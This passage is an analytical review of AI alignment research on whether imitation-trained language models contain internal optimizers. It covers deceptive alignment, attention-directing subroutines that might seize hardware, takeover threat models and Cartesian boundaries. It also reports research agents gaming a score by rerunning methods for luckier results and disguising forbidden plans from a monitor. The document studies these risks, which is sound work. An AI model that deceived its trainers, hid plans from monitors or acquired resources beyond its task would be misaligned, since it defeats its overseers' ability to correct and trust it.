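This kind of inference usually needs *realizability* to converge on an exact imitation, meaning that the learner can represent the true process, here the researcher, as one of its hypotheses. Kosoy thought that the networks of 2022 were too small to contain a brain but were gradually getting closer. Matching a brain's parameter count would not be enough, because the network must represent the brain so well that the remaining errors behave like random noise.

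As networks grow, she expects them to enter a range she calls pseudorealizability, where the hypotheses include a direct description of the brain. That description is very long, so its starting probability is very low. But brains are not random, and a reasoner could infer some of their features from the rest of the world, for instance from evolutionary history. A hypothesis that includes such a reasoner does not have to spell those features out.

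Suppose, using invented numbers, that directly describing everything in the researcher's mind that affects her writing takes 1,000,000 bits. A second hypothesis uses 50,000 bits to describe a reasoner that infers 200,000 of those bits from its knowledge of the world, and describes the other 800,000 directly, for a total of 850,000 bits. If both hypotheses predict her text equally well, the second one's shorter length favours it by a factor of 2 to the power of 150,000. More of her text would not change this factor, since the two hypotheses make the same predictions about it.

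So far the argument favours a model that makes inferences about people, and such a model need not have goals. Kosoy gives two reasons why a complete, passive model of the world, with brains as one part of it, would lose to other hypotheses. It would take too much computation, and it would need complicated bridge rules, which connect a description of the world to the data the learner receives. She expects the winning hypotheses to be agents that reason about the world better than the training process does. She expects agents because of her own theories, infra-Bayesianism and infra-Bayesian physicalism, which concern how an agent should reason when none of its hypotheses describes the world completely. In these theories, reasoning well about what is true cannot be fully separated from reasoning well about what to do.

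She predicts that an AI will go from imitating an optimizer to optimizing in order to imitate before it succeeds at any task that requires reasoning as sophisticated as inferring properties of human brains from the wider world. She could not turn this into a concrete milestone, but she found it very believable that the models of 2022 had not reached that point.

Another participant restated the argument without her theories. A model might learn that people use several strategies of reasoning, such as deduction, searching visual memory and drawing analogies. It could then search for the strategy that best fits the current text. That would be simpler than learning the evolutionary, cultural and educational history that explains why a person uses one strategy rather than another. This version is easier to believe but establishes less. A search over several strategies is a modest kind of optimization,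 aimed only at predicting the next token, and the restatement doesn't show that it would become an agent with its own view of the world.

Hubinger and colleagues (2023) reach part of Kosoy's conclusion with a shorter argument. They consider only models that predict text well enough to handle other cognitive tasks at a human level or above. They rule out that such a model is a loose collection of heuristics, because predicting agents like humans should require some degree of optimization. They also rule out a simulator that merely picks from a repertoire of humans, because a language model has to be able to predict the world. But two of the possibilities they keep are not agents: a predictive model of the world with a fixed understanding of how its data come from that world, and a general inductor, which weighs many hypotheses about the source of its data. The claim that good predictors optimize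 is therefore not enough for Kosoy's argument, which also needs her claim that a sophisticated enough reasoner must be an agent. That claim depends on theories that nobody in the exchange connected to the behaviour of a trained network.

### Speed against simplicity

The first objection to Kosoy's argument concerned computation. A learning procedure such as gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, has a short description but takes a long time to run. A preference for short hypotheses therefore favours a reasoner that does its own learning inside the network, while a preference for fast ones counts heavily against it. The participant who raised the objection thought speed was the better guide as long as running a model takes much less computation than training it.

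Training uses far more computation than a reasoner inside the network can use to write a paper. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as a forward pass, because the procedure also has to work out how to change the weights, so training on a trillion tokens takes about as much as three trillion forward passes. The reasoner has one forward pass to choose each token, or about 10,000 for a whole paper.

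Kosoy at first took the objection as a proposal to penalize slow models during training, and gave three reasons to doubt this would help. First, emulating a brain is already so complex that an internal optimizer would add little computation, especially as it need not resemble any learning method that people use, so only an extreme penalty could exclude it. Second, developers can shape a network's preferences only so far before learning becomes infeasible. Third, an extreme penalty might make the model generalize badly. She found Christiano's suggestion of using the smallest circuit that does the job the most appealing version of the idea, but it works only for inputs of a fixed size. Christiano mentions another way a penalty could fail in his own post. A model that has to answer quickly may do best by searching internally for a procedure that answers slowly, because such a procedure is quicker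 to find.

The participant had meant to describe existing networks, not to propose a penalty. Many very simple hypotheses take too long to compute for a transformer to represent them, which seemed to contradict Kosoy's assumption that transformers prefer simplicity. She replied that her assumption already included a limit on computation, and he accepted this. Someone else suggested that he was underrating gradient descent's ability to find efficient reasoners. He did expect training to find them eventually, but he was still betting that the computation they need better predicts how hard they are to find than their complexity does, because there are many simple ways to turn computation into optimization and few that use little computation.

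Another participant answered that training does not reward a network for being faster than gradient descent. Training often includes regularization, a pressure towards smaller or fewer weights, which works much more like a preference for simplicity than for speed. Speed does limit which solutions fit into the network. That limit would matter a great deal if good solutions were rare and barely fit, but networks seem to have plenty of good solutions.

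Neither side had measurements. The limit on computation is strongest as an objection to Kosoy's argument if the internal optimizer would have to learn about the world from scratch in each forward pass. It is much weaker if the optimizer uses knowledge already stored in the weights, and hardly applies if the optimizer only searches briefly among a few strategies.

### Whether this is only inner alignment

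Two participants thought the distinction was unnecessary. One asked whether it was just another name for the difference between inner alignment and inner misalignment, since a system that imitates an optimizer is still an optimizer. The other agreed, adding that if the real concern is that systems that optimize in order to imitate will generalize better or pursue simpler goals, it would be clearer to talk about generalization or simple goals.

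The objection is right that the harm an optimizer does depends on its objective. But a search can have the right or wrong objective whether the model is imitating an optimizer or optimizing in order to imitate.

| | The search has the right aim | The search has a wrong aim |
|---|---|---|
| Imitated optimization | A simulated researcher looks for flaws in her proof, as the real one would | A simulated researcher looks for results that will impress readers, although the real one would not |
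| Imitating optimization | The network searches for the most likely next token | The network searches for something that matched the most likely token only in training |

Participants in the 2019 discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?* had already considered the top right-hand case. One of them argued that observing people would quickly rule out the hypothesis that they are dangerously powerful planners, since they never act like it, but that many observations might not rule out human-like planning towards a slightly incorrect goal. The argument is weaker against a model that optimizes in order to imitate. An internal search used to predict a cautious person produces cautious text however powerful the search is, so observing the text does not rule out a powerful search.

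The distinction also helps decide what evidence to collect. One can check imitated optimization by comparing a simulated researcher's notes with the real researcher's, but finding a search that leaves no trace in the text requires looking inside the network.

### Planning inside language models

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 interpretability paper by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". The researchers found that internal features representing "rabbit" and the alternative "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They also found that the planned word influenced the words before it. When they suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote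 a different line that ended in "habit", and when they inserted features for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

Not every model plans in every task. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Jatin Nainani and colleagues set out criteria for telling planning from improvisation and applied them to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model. They found that it improvised on the same kind of poem, and that when it wrote short computer programs, it switched between planning and improvising, even from one token to the next. They also compared the model before and after it was trained to follow instructions, and concluded that this training refined planning that was already there. This comparison matters because Claude 3.5 Haiku had also gone through training beyond prediction, so the rhyming result alone cannot show that prediction was enough to produce planning.

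These findings are evidence that a language model sometimes looks beyond the next token, but they do not show which kind of optimization it contains. Poets often choose a rhyme first and write towards it. A network that copies how poets work would have "rabbit" active at the line break. So would a network that works out what a poet would write, because knowing the likely last word makes the earlier words easier to predict. Suppressing the feature would change the line in both cases. The network also may not be searching at all in the sense defined earlier, because two candidate words may become active through simple association, without any step that scores them against an objective.

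An experiment to separate the two accounts would need a case where the person's best choice differs from her most likely one. Suppose a model is continuing the work of a poet who reliably misses good rhymes. If the network represents the better rhyme, rejects it as unlike her and writes towards the worse one, it is choosing words for their resemblance to hers. If it never represents the better rhyme, it may simply be reproducing her habits. For a researcher, the equivalent would be a proof with an error she would overlook. Even a clear result would apply only to that model and that task, since Christiano expects most systems to do some of both.

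### What reinforcement learning changes

The exchange under Christiano's post was almost entirely about models that learn by prediction. Developers usually then train these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, whether or not a person would have produced them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward reflects which outputs human raters prefer. This further training can change a model's behavior a lot. In an example from a later debate about imitation learning, an agent learns to play Pac-Man by imitating people who are always very kind to the ghosts. If its developers then train it to raise its score, it will soon stop being kind, because kindness earns no points.

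Hubinger and colleagues (2023) ask whether a language model is still a predictor after RLHF. It might be, if the training only changes what the model predicts. Just as a prompt can make the model predict a careful researcher's text, RLHF might make it predict the text of whichever author the raters would like best. They call this the *RLHF conditioning hypothesis*, which holds that the result of RLHF is well described as the original predictor under a particular condition, and not as some sort of agent. They find the hypothesis plausible but uncertain.

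If the hypothesis is true, developers can think about which condition would be safe and choose rewards that lead to it. If it is false, the model may be an agent that optimizes for its own objective, possibly while deceiving its developers, and there is no reason to expect a different condition to stop it.

The paper describes two ways in which the hypothesis could fail, depending on whether training has high path-dependence, meaning that the final model depends heavily on the route that training took. If it does, the danger is that training reuses planning machinery the model already has. A model that predicts people well must contain some machinery for long-term planning, because people plan. At the start of RLHF, it might predict a very helpful person and use this machinery to work out what that person would do. But it no longer has to predict text in general, and the reward doesn't require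 a complete model of the helpful person. Gradient descent can remove the rest and keep the core planning process, which then selects the model's own outputs instead of representing someone else's planning.

If path-dependence is low, training tends towards the simplest model that earns a high reward, wherever it started. A model that predicts a helpful author may not be the simplest. When a prompt describes the author, the network does not have to store that description. After RLHF there is no such prompt, so the weights must specify exactly what kind of helpful author to predict. This may take more bits than specifying an agent with a simple goal of its own, which works out what will earn reward and produces it in order to get through training.

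Hubinger and colleagues think the hypothesis is substantially more likely to hold when path-dependence is high. The main argument for it is that RLHF begins with a model that is probably a predictor, and this matters more when the starting point affects the result. Developers could then make the hypothesis more likely to hold by mixing ordinary prediction into the later training, or by penalizing the model for moving too far from its original distribution, so that it has to keep its general ability to predict. If the hypothesis fails anyway, they could avoid RLHF and steer the predictor by other means, such as prompting it to reason in steps.

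The first failure would be hard to notice in a simulated researcher, because the model would still write in her style and go through her usual steps. Early in training, those steps would have served her aims, but later the model would produce them because they scored well. In Christiano's terms, optimization that began downstream of imitation would have become independent of it.

### Automated researchers in August 2026

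The systems that now carry out alignment research fit this last group better than either of Christiano's. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8, a commercial Anthropic model with extensive alignment training. The agents were asked to raise a score, not to predict what a particular researcher would write.

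The score measured how well a smaller model avoided one of ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs (known as sycophancy) or complying with disguised harmful requests. For each kind, the agents worked with three to five tests. If a test has a maximum of 1, the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves is

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

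where the baseline is the smaller model's score before any training. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean across the tests, which falls to zero if a method achieves no improvement on even one of them.

Four agents first surveyed the published literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A separate monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. Each agent then trained the smaller model for about 30 minutes on one processor, received a score and posted it where the other agents could build on it. The researchers disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. They also kept one test for each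 misbehaviour hidden from the agents.

The agents improved the score in all ten cases. Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed 26% of the gap for sycophancy, 67% for disguised harmful requests, 82% for deception and 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). The leading method also beat the untrained model on every hidden test. However, scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by up to 12 points, and still passed the check for damage because the samples were too small to rule out chance.

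Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten misbehaviours, with up to eight hours for each idea. In all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also inflated because it is the best of about 150 attempts. In three of the seven cases, no human idea both passed the check for damage and scored above zero. Thirty runs that started from human ideas did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

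This work still involves a good deal of imitation. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed one published approach, and for power seeking, 95% used a standard family of techniques. In a single trial, removing the literature survey reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. But methods were selected by experiment and kept because they scored well, regardless of who might have thought of them. Most of this optimization took place in proposals, code and scores that people could read.

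The agents sometimes pursued the score in ways their designers had forbidden. A second monitor, which read the full record of the work including the agents' written reasoning, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent ran the same method again hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents imitated the format of the tests in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. The cheating does not show which kind of optimization produced it, since human researchers also repeat experiments until they like the answer. An agent could have learned to do this from people or from being rewarded for high scores.

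The team also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spend about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten misbehaviours, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

Wentworth's assurance that simulated researchers would do no worse than real ones does not apply to these agents, because they are not supposed to match any real researcher's work. Chen and colleagues rely on hidden tests, audits and monitors instead, and say that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Such research includes much of the conceptual work for which people originally proposed simulating researchers.

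## Internal optimizers that serve the prediction task

A trained model might contain an internal optimizer whose only aim is to predict the target researcher accurately. Its objective would match the one the developers chose, so the remaining danger would be what it might do to make its predictions accurate. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced imitator of humans would very likely not cause human extinction, and they answer six arguments to the contrary.

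Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans who did would accept human extinction. A system that took control and then let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation of a person on both counts, and easy to distinguish from one. Since training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, they think anyone who predicts such an outcome must support every step with great care.

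When Grilo (2024) shared a preprint of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader accepted its conclusion but objected to this reasoning. The reader argued that no human has controlled humanity because no human has been able to, so there are no data on what people would do with that much power. The reader expected that some would use it to subjugate everyone else, and thought imitators are safe only because they will not be very powerful, which can't be relied on in the long run. Grilo replied that people care less about further resources the more they have, and that hardly anyone would want human extinction, since it would kill their own family and friends. The reader was also fairly confident that hardly anyone would want extinction, but noted that this extrapolates far beyond experience.

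The objection weakens the claim about control more than the claim about extinction. It also matters less when developers can choose someone trustworthy to imitate. But Cohen and Hutter rely partly on human weakness. One of the six arguments is that an imitator continuing a story about a superintelligent AI might act out the AI's takeover. They answer that the human author does not know how to take over the world, so a faithful continuation would not contain a working plan. To predict the author well, a more capable predictor would have to leave its extra ability out of the text. The arguments below explain why it might use that ability for something else.

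### The part that directs attention

Some people who wanted to build a superintelligence that only answers questions, often called an oracle, supposed that it would need no goals. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky replied that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it must choose what information to acquire and which ways of solving a problem to try.

Cohen and Hutter apply this to imitators. Predicting a person very well sometimes requires deciding where to direct attention, and those decisions must serve the goal of accurate prediction. Most goals are easiest to achieve with complete control over humanity and its resources. They conclude that the part of the model that directs attention will recognize this and seek control.

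One reply is that developers train predictors on fixed data, so a model never gains anything by seizing resources and should not learn to do so. A 2022 forum post, *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, argues that long before a predictor could break out of its computer, it would be making thousands of decisions per second about which inputs to attend to and which computations to run. Training would have shaped all of these decisions to improve accuracy. If the predictor later became able to take over more hardware, it would naturally generalize by using that ability to improve accuracy too. The post offers this only as a default assumption.

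Cohen and Hutter reject the inference that an agent which directs attention will also seek control. Such an agent chooses between actions using a model of their consequences, and Cohen and Hutter compare two models it might have. Model N covers only the computation that produces the prediction, and ends when the computation ends. In Model M, the same choices change the state of a physical computer, which can affect the rest of the Earth. Both models contain plenty of knowledge about the Earth, since the system has to predict people who live there, but only Model M includes the effects of the system's own choices on the Earth.

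One argument is that Model N explains everything the attention-director has experienced. Engineers build computers so that a running program affects the outside world only through its output, and what happens after the output doesn't affect whether this prediction is accurate. A hardware fault could in principle let the computation affect the world in other ways, but this would have to happen once before the attention-director had any experience of it. An agent that believes Model N has no reason to look for such a fault.

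A system that predicts people must understand the Earth, including the computer it runs on, but Cohen and Hutter argue that this understanding does not by itself provide Model M. To choose an action, an agent must compare it with others that it will not take, and a complete description of the Earth includes only the action it does take. To evaluate the others, Model M needs a rule for altering the state of one particular computer to match each option, and the laws of physics do not supply that rule.

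Even a small increase in complexity could matter. In the kind of inference Kosoy described, a hypothesis that takes 20 more bits to write down than another is about a million times less likely if both predict equally well. But nobody has measured how many bits Model M would add in a real network. Hubinger and colleagues expect predictors eventually to benefit from *situational awareness*, an understanding of their own place in the world. It could help them predict how developers select training data, what other AI systems write, and what they wrote themselves if their own outputs end up in the data. A network that had learned all this would already have many of Model M's parts, though it would still need some reason to use them when choosing what to compute.

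The attention-director would have such a reason if its aim extended beyond the current prediction. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish an agent that minimizes its loss from one that maximizes its long-run accuracy. The second agent might predict badly now to make later predictions easier. Model N is no use to that agent, because much of what it aims for happens after the computation ends.

A commenter on the 2022 post argued that training works against this kind of patience. Suppose developers release a predictor *m*, collect new data from a world in which people are using it, and train a successor *μ* on those data. Training looks for the *μ* that minimizes

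E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼P_*m* [loss(*μ*(*y*), *x*)]

where *y* is a context, *x* is what came next, and P_*m* is the distribution of data that *m* helped to create. If the distribution were P_*μ* instead, a predictor could lower its loss by making the world more predictable. But ordinary training holds the data fixed while it adjusts *μ*. Any part of the network that sacrifices accuracy now for an easier future raises the loss, and training weakens it.

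If a model's outputs reappear in its training data, they provide evidence for Model M, but the model still gets no credit for changing the world. It gets that credit only if some process selects models according to what happens after they act. Cohen and Hutter's reply is strong for a network trained on fixed text to predict one token at a time, but it weakens as either of these kinds of feedback from the world is added.

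### Plans computed and plans carried out

In a January 2023 tweet, Yudkowsky wrote that a system able to simulate a human doing mathematics or means-end reasoning (working out which actions would achieve a goal) must have that ability somewhere inside it. Cohen and Hutter reconstruct an argument with a second step, which is not in the tweet as they quote it. In this step, the subroutine that does the reasoning discovers that it can best achieve its ends by controlling humans, and so it controls them.

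They object that "means-end reasoning" means different things in the two steps. People plan fairly well but somewhat lazily, they argue, and a planner that used every available resource would be very different. They see no reason why simulating such a planner would help to predict events on Earth. This objection needs some qualification, since Yudkowsky's factoring example shows that prediction can reward a search more powerful than anything the text's writer did. But a powerful search for the factors of 3127 is still a search over numbers, and it does not have to cover possible uses of the world's computers.

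Their other, more basic objection is that the argument gives no reason why any part of the imitator would carry out a planning subroutine's plan. Such a subroutine needs a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do. If the goal is to manufacture computers and the actions are keystrokes that send emails and access a bank account, the subroutine returns a list of keystrokes, but no computers get made unless something presses the keys.

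Cohen and Hutter consider one exception. Running the subroutine writes values into the computer's memory, so if the available actions consisted of writing to those memory locations, finishing the plan would also carry it out. But the imitator has the subroutine because it needs to simulate human planning, and humans do not plan by choosing the contents of their own computer's memory.

This rebuttal applies even if the optimizer plans a century ahead, because the subroutine could still only return a plan. But it assumes that nothing connects the plan to the world, which is often false of current systems. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents built on language models as a core that predicts text, joined to engineered software that gives it tools and control. Such a system can turn a list of keystrokes into sent emails. People can also make the connection by carrying out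 a plan themselves. Hubinger and colleagues discuss doing this with plans that a predictive model generates for reducing the risk from AI.

In both cases, though, the plan that takes effect is the written one. If the prediction is accurate, this is a plan the target researcher would have written. Plans that the network computed and discarded remain inside it. The tools or readers make the imitator more dangerous only if the network writes a bad plan, or if it can use its connection to the tools without writing one.

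### Acting optimally or acting as she would

The AI researcher David Krueger raised a different possibility in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). A flexible model trained to imitate human decisions should learn an approximation of the process behind them, which involves planning. It will probably not learn that process exactly, so it might plan in a way that is not aligned with human aims and that leads it to seek power as a means to other ends. In his example, a person plans only a limited number of steps ahead, but the model infers that she plans without a limit.

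He later clarified that the learned planning might be superhuman, since this is presumably simpler to describe than human planning. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction, "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would". An imitator may therefore model some of its data as optimal pursuit of X, and then pursue X optimally in similar situations. If the best way to guarantee X is to control humanity first, the imitation becomes dangerous.

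Whether the simpler explanation is favored depends on how often the data contradict it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the optimal version takes 100 fewer bits to describe but loses 5 bits of accuracy whenever the researcher does something an optimal planner would not, such as abandoning a nearly finished proof. Its advantage is gone after 20 such occasions, and after 40 the human version is favored by a factor of 2^100. Carlson's chess results show a similar but smaller penalty where people did not play the engine's choice.

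Cohen and Hutter argue that there would be many contradictions. No human has ever taken over the world to make sure a project succeeds, so even people who agonize for hours over the wording of a paper are easy to distinguish from an optimal planner that would. Even if people acted optimally in a few situations, a predictor would have to explain all the data, and it would be cumbersome to suppose that people act like optimal planners in those situations and like people everywhere else. Developers also couldn't accidentally train on only optimal actions, because humans generally can't recognize them.

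These answers are convincing against a model that replaces the researcher with an optimal planner in every respect, but less convincing against Krueger's own example. A researcher who thinks five years ahead and one who thinks fifty years ahead might choose the same experiment this month and describe it in the same words. If the training data are mostly papers, few passages would reveal the difference. Cohen and Hutter add that when a better explanation is close to the one a model has learned, an advanced learning algorithm will probably find it, but this is true only if the data distinguish the two explanations.

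Krueger was unsure how serious the problem was. He noted that mistakes in imitation might be fairly harmless, and that developers could exclude planning by restricting the kinds of model they train. In the discussion of *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, another participant proposed a discriminator, a second system for distinguishing the imitator from the person. If a person could take over her AI lab by force but doesn't, the discriminator should detect an imitator that does. The participant acknowledged that this requires an argument that the discriminator still works in new situations, and perhaps that it can inspect the imitator's internals. Krueger replied that he did not expect developers working to a deadline to build an imitator good enough to pass an ideal discriminator.

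He also warned against trusting supervised learning just because it improves the answer to one input at a time. He thought this intuition had some validity, but a system might still act as if it sought to influence the world, depending on its task and on details such as how developers choose between models. If a laboratory keeps whichever predictor was most useful over a year, it selects for effects that no single training step measured.

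### Searching over programs

Hubinger and colleagues have two further worries about optimizers whose only goal is good prediction. Both concern *internal cognitive resource management*, which is how a model allocates its computation.

A capable predictor may encounter a problem that none of its existing methods can solve. One efficient response is to search for a program that can. That program may have aims of its own, but the predictor will run it anyway, because it accepts any program that helps it predict. An aligned agent would try to avoid this, because it would regard creating a misaligned AI as a bad outcome. Hubinger and colleagues call these tiling or forwarding problems, since a safe system may pass its work to an unsafe one.

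Cohen and Hutter's replies do not resolve this worry. Their case for Model N assumes that long training shaped the attention-director. A program that the network has just found has no such history and only had to pass whatever test the search applied. If it forms its beliefs from its inputs, it too will model nothing beyond the computation. But the network's weights may already contain a lot of knowledge about people, computers and AI development, and the search could find a program that uses it.

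The limits on computation discussed under Christiano's post provide some protection, because searching over programs takes much more computation than searching over candidate words. Hubinger and colleagues suggest having the model audit itself for such searches during training. This works only if the model can audit them before it can run them. If auditing them is harder than running them, they would rely more on reasoning in written steps, so that no single forward pass needs to run the whole search.

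### The Cartesian boundary

The other worry is that a model that manages its resources efficiently may start to treat the rest of the world as a resource too. It might then optimize the entire world to help it make predictions. Hubinger and colleagues think that to rule this out, developers would need to be confident that the model respects the correct *Cartesian boundary*, the line between an agent and its environment.

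*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* describes a boundary that separates an agent's internal states from the states of its environment. Observations cross the boundary inwards, and actions cross it outwards. For a predictor with the correct boundary, the observation is the text so far, the internal states are the activity of the network, the action is a set of probabilities for the next token, and everything else is environment. If the boundary were too wide, it might include other machines in the data centre, and the predictor might treat them like its own network, as something to rearrange whenever that helps it predict.

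No line between an agent and its environment exists in physics. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* calls such lines, or Cartesian boundaries, "part of the map, not the territory", and leaves open what an agent would do on discovering this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts agents that stand outside their environment with agents that are physical parts of it, made of changeable pieces. Every real predictor is also a physical part of its environment. Cohen and Hutter reply that an agent must treat its actions as inputs or outputs of some model in order to compare them at all, so drawing a line is not a philosophical mistake. Both points can be true, because the need for a line does not determine where it goes.

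Model N amounts to a narrow Cartesian boundary drawn around a single computation. Cohen and Hutter argue that the narrow version is simpler and that training should favour it. Hubinger and colleagues also hope that correct boundaries are more natural than incorrect ones. If that hope fails, Hubinger's group would rely on tools for inspecting the network, because a model's behaviour will rarely show which boundary it has. The two groups differ mainly in how confident they are about the relative simplicity of these boundaries, which has not been measured.

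A correct boundary between the predictor and the world would not be enough by itself. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* separates agents that value states of the environment from agents that value their own actions. A predictor that wants the world to contain as many of its accurate predictions as possible has a reason to acquire more computers, even if it understands that boundary clearly. A predictor that values only giving the right answer to the present input has much less reason to do so. Even then, the post warns that an agent that reasons about consequences over a short horizon would take over the world if it could do so fast enough. One forward pass leaves almost no time for this, but a model that works for several hours before answering has a much longer horizon, even if it cares about nothing after the answer.

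### A theorem search inside the network

Suppose a user gives a model the opening of a paper that the target researcher has not written. In it, she announces that she has proved a conjecture using a new lemma, a smaller result that helps prove the main one. The model has to state the lemma before writing any of the proof. An optimizer inside the network generates candidate lemmas, tries to prove the conjecture from each, and scores them by how likely she would have been to use them. It runs out of computation before it can prove the conjecture from any of them.

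Cohen and Hutter would expect the network to divide its probability among the best candidates and accept a somewhat higher loss. According to the attention-director argument, the part of the network that allocates computation would treat the shortage as one more problem to solve, and would obtain more machines if it could. Which view is right depends on whether that part treats anything outside the network as something it can affect. In many similar failures during training, only better use of the network's own computation ever helped. This favours Cohen and Hutter's view, unless the optimizer can work out from its general knowledge that other computers would help too.

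The theorem search is also means-end reasoning. Its goal is a proof and its available actions are steps of logical inference, so it can return nothing more than a proof. It could directly harm someone only if it could also take other kinds of actions, and predicting a mathematician doesn't require the network to add any.

Krueger's concern would show up in the scores. If the network had learned to look for the best lemma instead of the one the simulated researcher would choose, the paper would contain a result that she would not have found. The person who asked for the paper might be delighted, but the reason to trust it was her judgement, and she would not have produced it. How likely the network is to learn this depends on how often the training data show her missing a better lemma, which published papers rarely record.

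If the network used its remaining computation to search for a better theorem prover, it might find one that supplies the right lemma while pursuing some other aim. The correct lemma would not reveal that aim, and the search tests only the lemma. The risk therefore depends on whether anything in the network or in training checks how the prover works.

If developers let the model rent computers and reward it for finished proofs, its experience would show that its choices affect the world, and it would earn reward for effects that come after each choice. Model N would no longer explain that experience, and software would carry out the plans the system wrote. Cohen and Hutter do not claim that such a system is safe. They consider reinforcement learners and other agents that plan over the long term a serious danger, in contrast to imitators.

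Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe all the leading language models of the time as reinforcement learners kept close to a purely predictive model by a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence defined earlier. They show that this constraint is no longer reliable for controlling an advanced agent when the predictive model is a Bayesian imitation of someone trustworthy, so keeping an agent close to a safe imitator may not make the agent safe.

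## Internal optimizers with goals of their own

An optimizer that controls a predictor's output could have an aim that the output does not reveal. Training usually works against any aim other than accurate prediction, because pursuing it tends to make the predictions less accurate, and the next update will correct the network. The exception is *deceptive alignment*, in which a model with another goal predicts well in training only because doing so serves that goal later. Hubinger and colleagues consider this the main way a model with a goal other than prediction could still predict text well.

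### The argument for deceptive alignment in a predictor

Cohen and Hutter set out the argument for a network that learns to imitate people. In outline, it runs as follows.

1. Many different settings of a network's weights would give high probability to what people wrote.
2. With one such setting, the network simulates what the person would write and outputs the resulting probabilities.
3. With another, an internal optimizer with some unrelated goal controls the output. It believes that it is running on a computer on Earth, that its outputs during training change the network's weights, and that its outputs after training will affect the world.
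4. If the optimizer predicted badly during training, the updates would change its weights and perhaps its goal. It therefore works out what the person would write and outputs that.
5. Both networks do equally well in training, so the training record cannot tell them apart.
6. After training, the optimizer can stop predicting and use its outputs to pursue its goal.

If an internal optimizer with its own goals were simulating a researcher, it would write sound papers as long as doing so served those goals. When asked how to test the next generation of AI systems, it might then propose a test in the researcher's style, but with a flaw that the real researcher would have noticed.

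The argument comes from the 2019 paper on learned optimization by Hubinger, van Merwijk and others, who claim only that deceptive alignment might happen. Cohen and Hutter point out that the paper's examples involve reinforcement learning agents, so they regard the version for imitators as only an analogue of the paper's argument. However, they report that Hubinger thinks the paper's position applies to all machine learning, including imitation.

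### The simplicity of the prediction goal

Hubinger and colleagues (2023) think the case for deceptive alignment is much weaker for predictors than for models with more complicated goals. They consider how a network could become deceptive when path-dependence is high and when it is low.

If path-dependence is high, the network may first learn a rough substitute for the intended goal, as an agent in a maze might learn to seek red things. Its understanding of which behaviour is rewarded then improves faster than its goal does. Once that understanding is good enough, an optimizer that still has the rough goal can keep training from changing it by behaving in the way that gets rewarded. If path-dependence is low, gradient descent favours the simplest network that scores well. Many long-term goals are simple, and an optimizer with any of them would have a reason to behave well during training.

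In both cases, deception has an advantage only if the intended goal is hard to describe, meaning that it takes many bits to specify to a network that already has a good model of the world. The model itself doesn't count, since honest and deceptive networks both need one. "Satisfy human preferences" takes many bits because the description has to pick out what counts as a preference from all the facts about people, while "give the most likely next token" takes very few. Nearly all the difficulty of prediction lies in modelling the world, so a network gains little by replacing the prediction goal with another simple goal.

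Hubinger and colleagues add two reasons for optimism. Deceptive alignment requires situational awareness, which they think helps only a little with predicting text. It also requires a long-term goal, since an optimizer without one has no reason to behave well now for a later benefit. Training on prediction rewards each token separately and never directly rewards such a goal.

They acknowledge, however, that situational awareness improves some predictions, and they expect training to produce it eventually. Jacob Pfau, a reader of their work, argued that it becomes more useful as developers filter training data more strictly, because a network that understands the filtering can predict which data remains. Hubinger replied that situational awareness matters in this kind of training, but less than in reinforcement learning, where a model acts directly in the world.

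The qualification about long-term goals is more serious. A network that predicts people already contains machinery for long-term planning, and gradient descent could repurpose it to produce a deceptive model. Hubinger and colleagues think this is especially likely once reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning would also remove much of the reassurance about situational awareness.

### How a predictor represents its data source

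To meet the prediction goal, a network has to know how the world produces its data as well as what the world is like. Hubinger and colleagues call this mapping from the world to the data the *camera*, after a thought experiment in which a model predicts what a security camera in a vault will show. If a thief steals a diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, a perfect prediction shows the diamond still in place. A language model's camera is the whole process by which events lead people to write, their writing reaches the internet, and developers collect, filter and divide it into tokens.

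During training, many descriptions of what the network is predicting fit the data equally well. It might be predicting "what this researcher posts on these websites" or "what the file of training data contains". The two give the same answer until someone tampers with the file. The network needs some rule for such cases, and for cases where nobody is collecting data.

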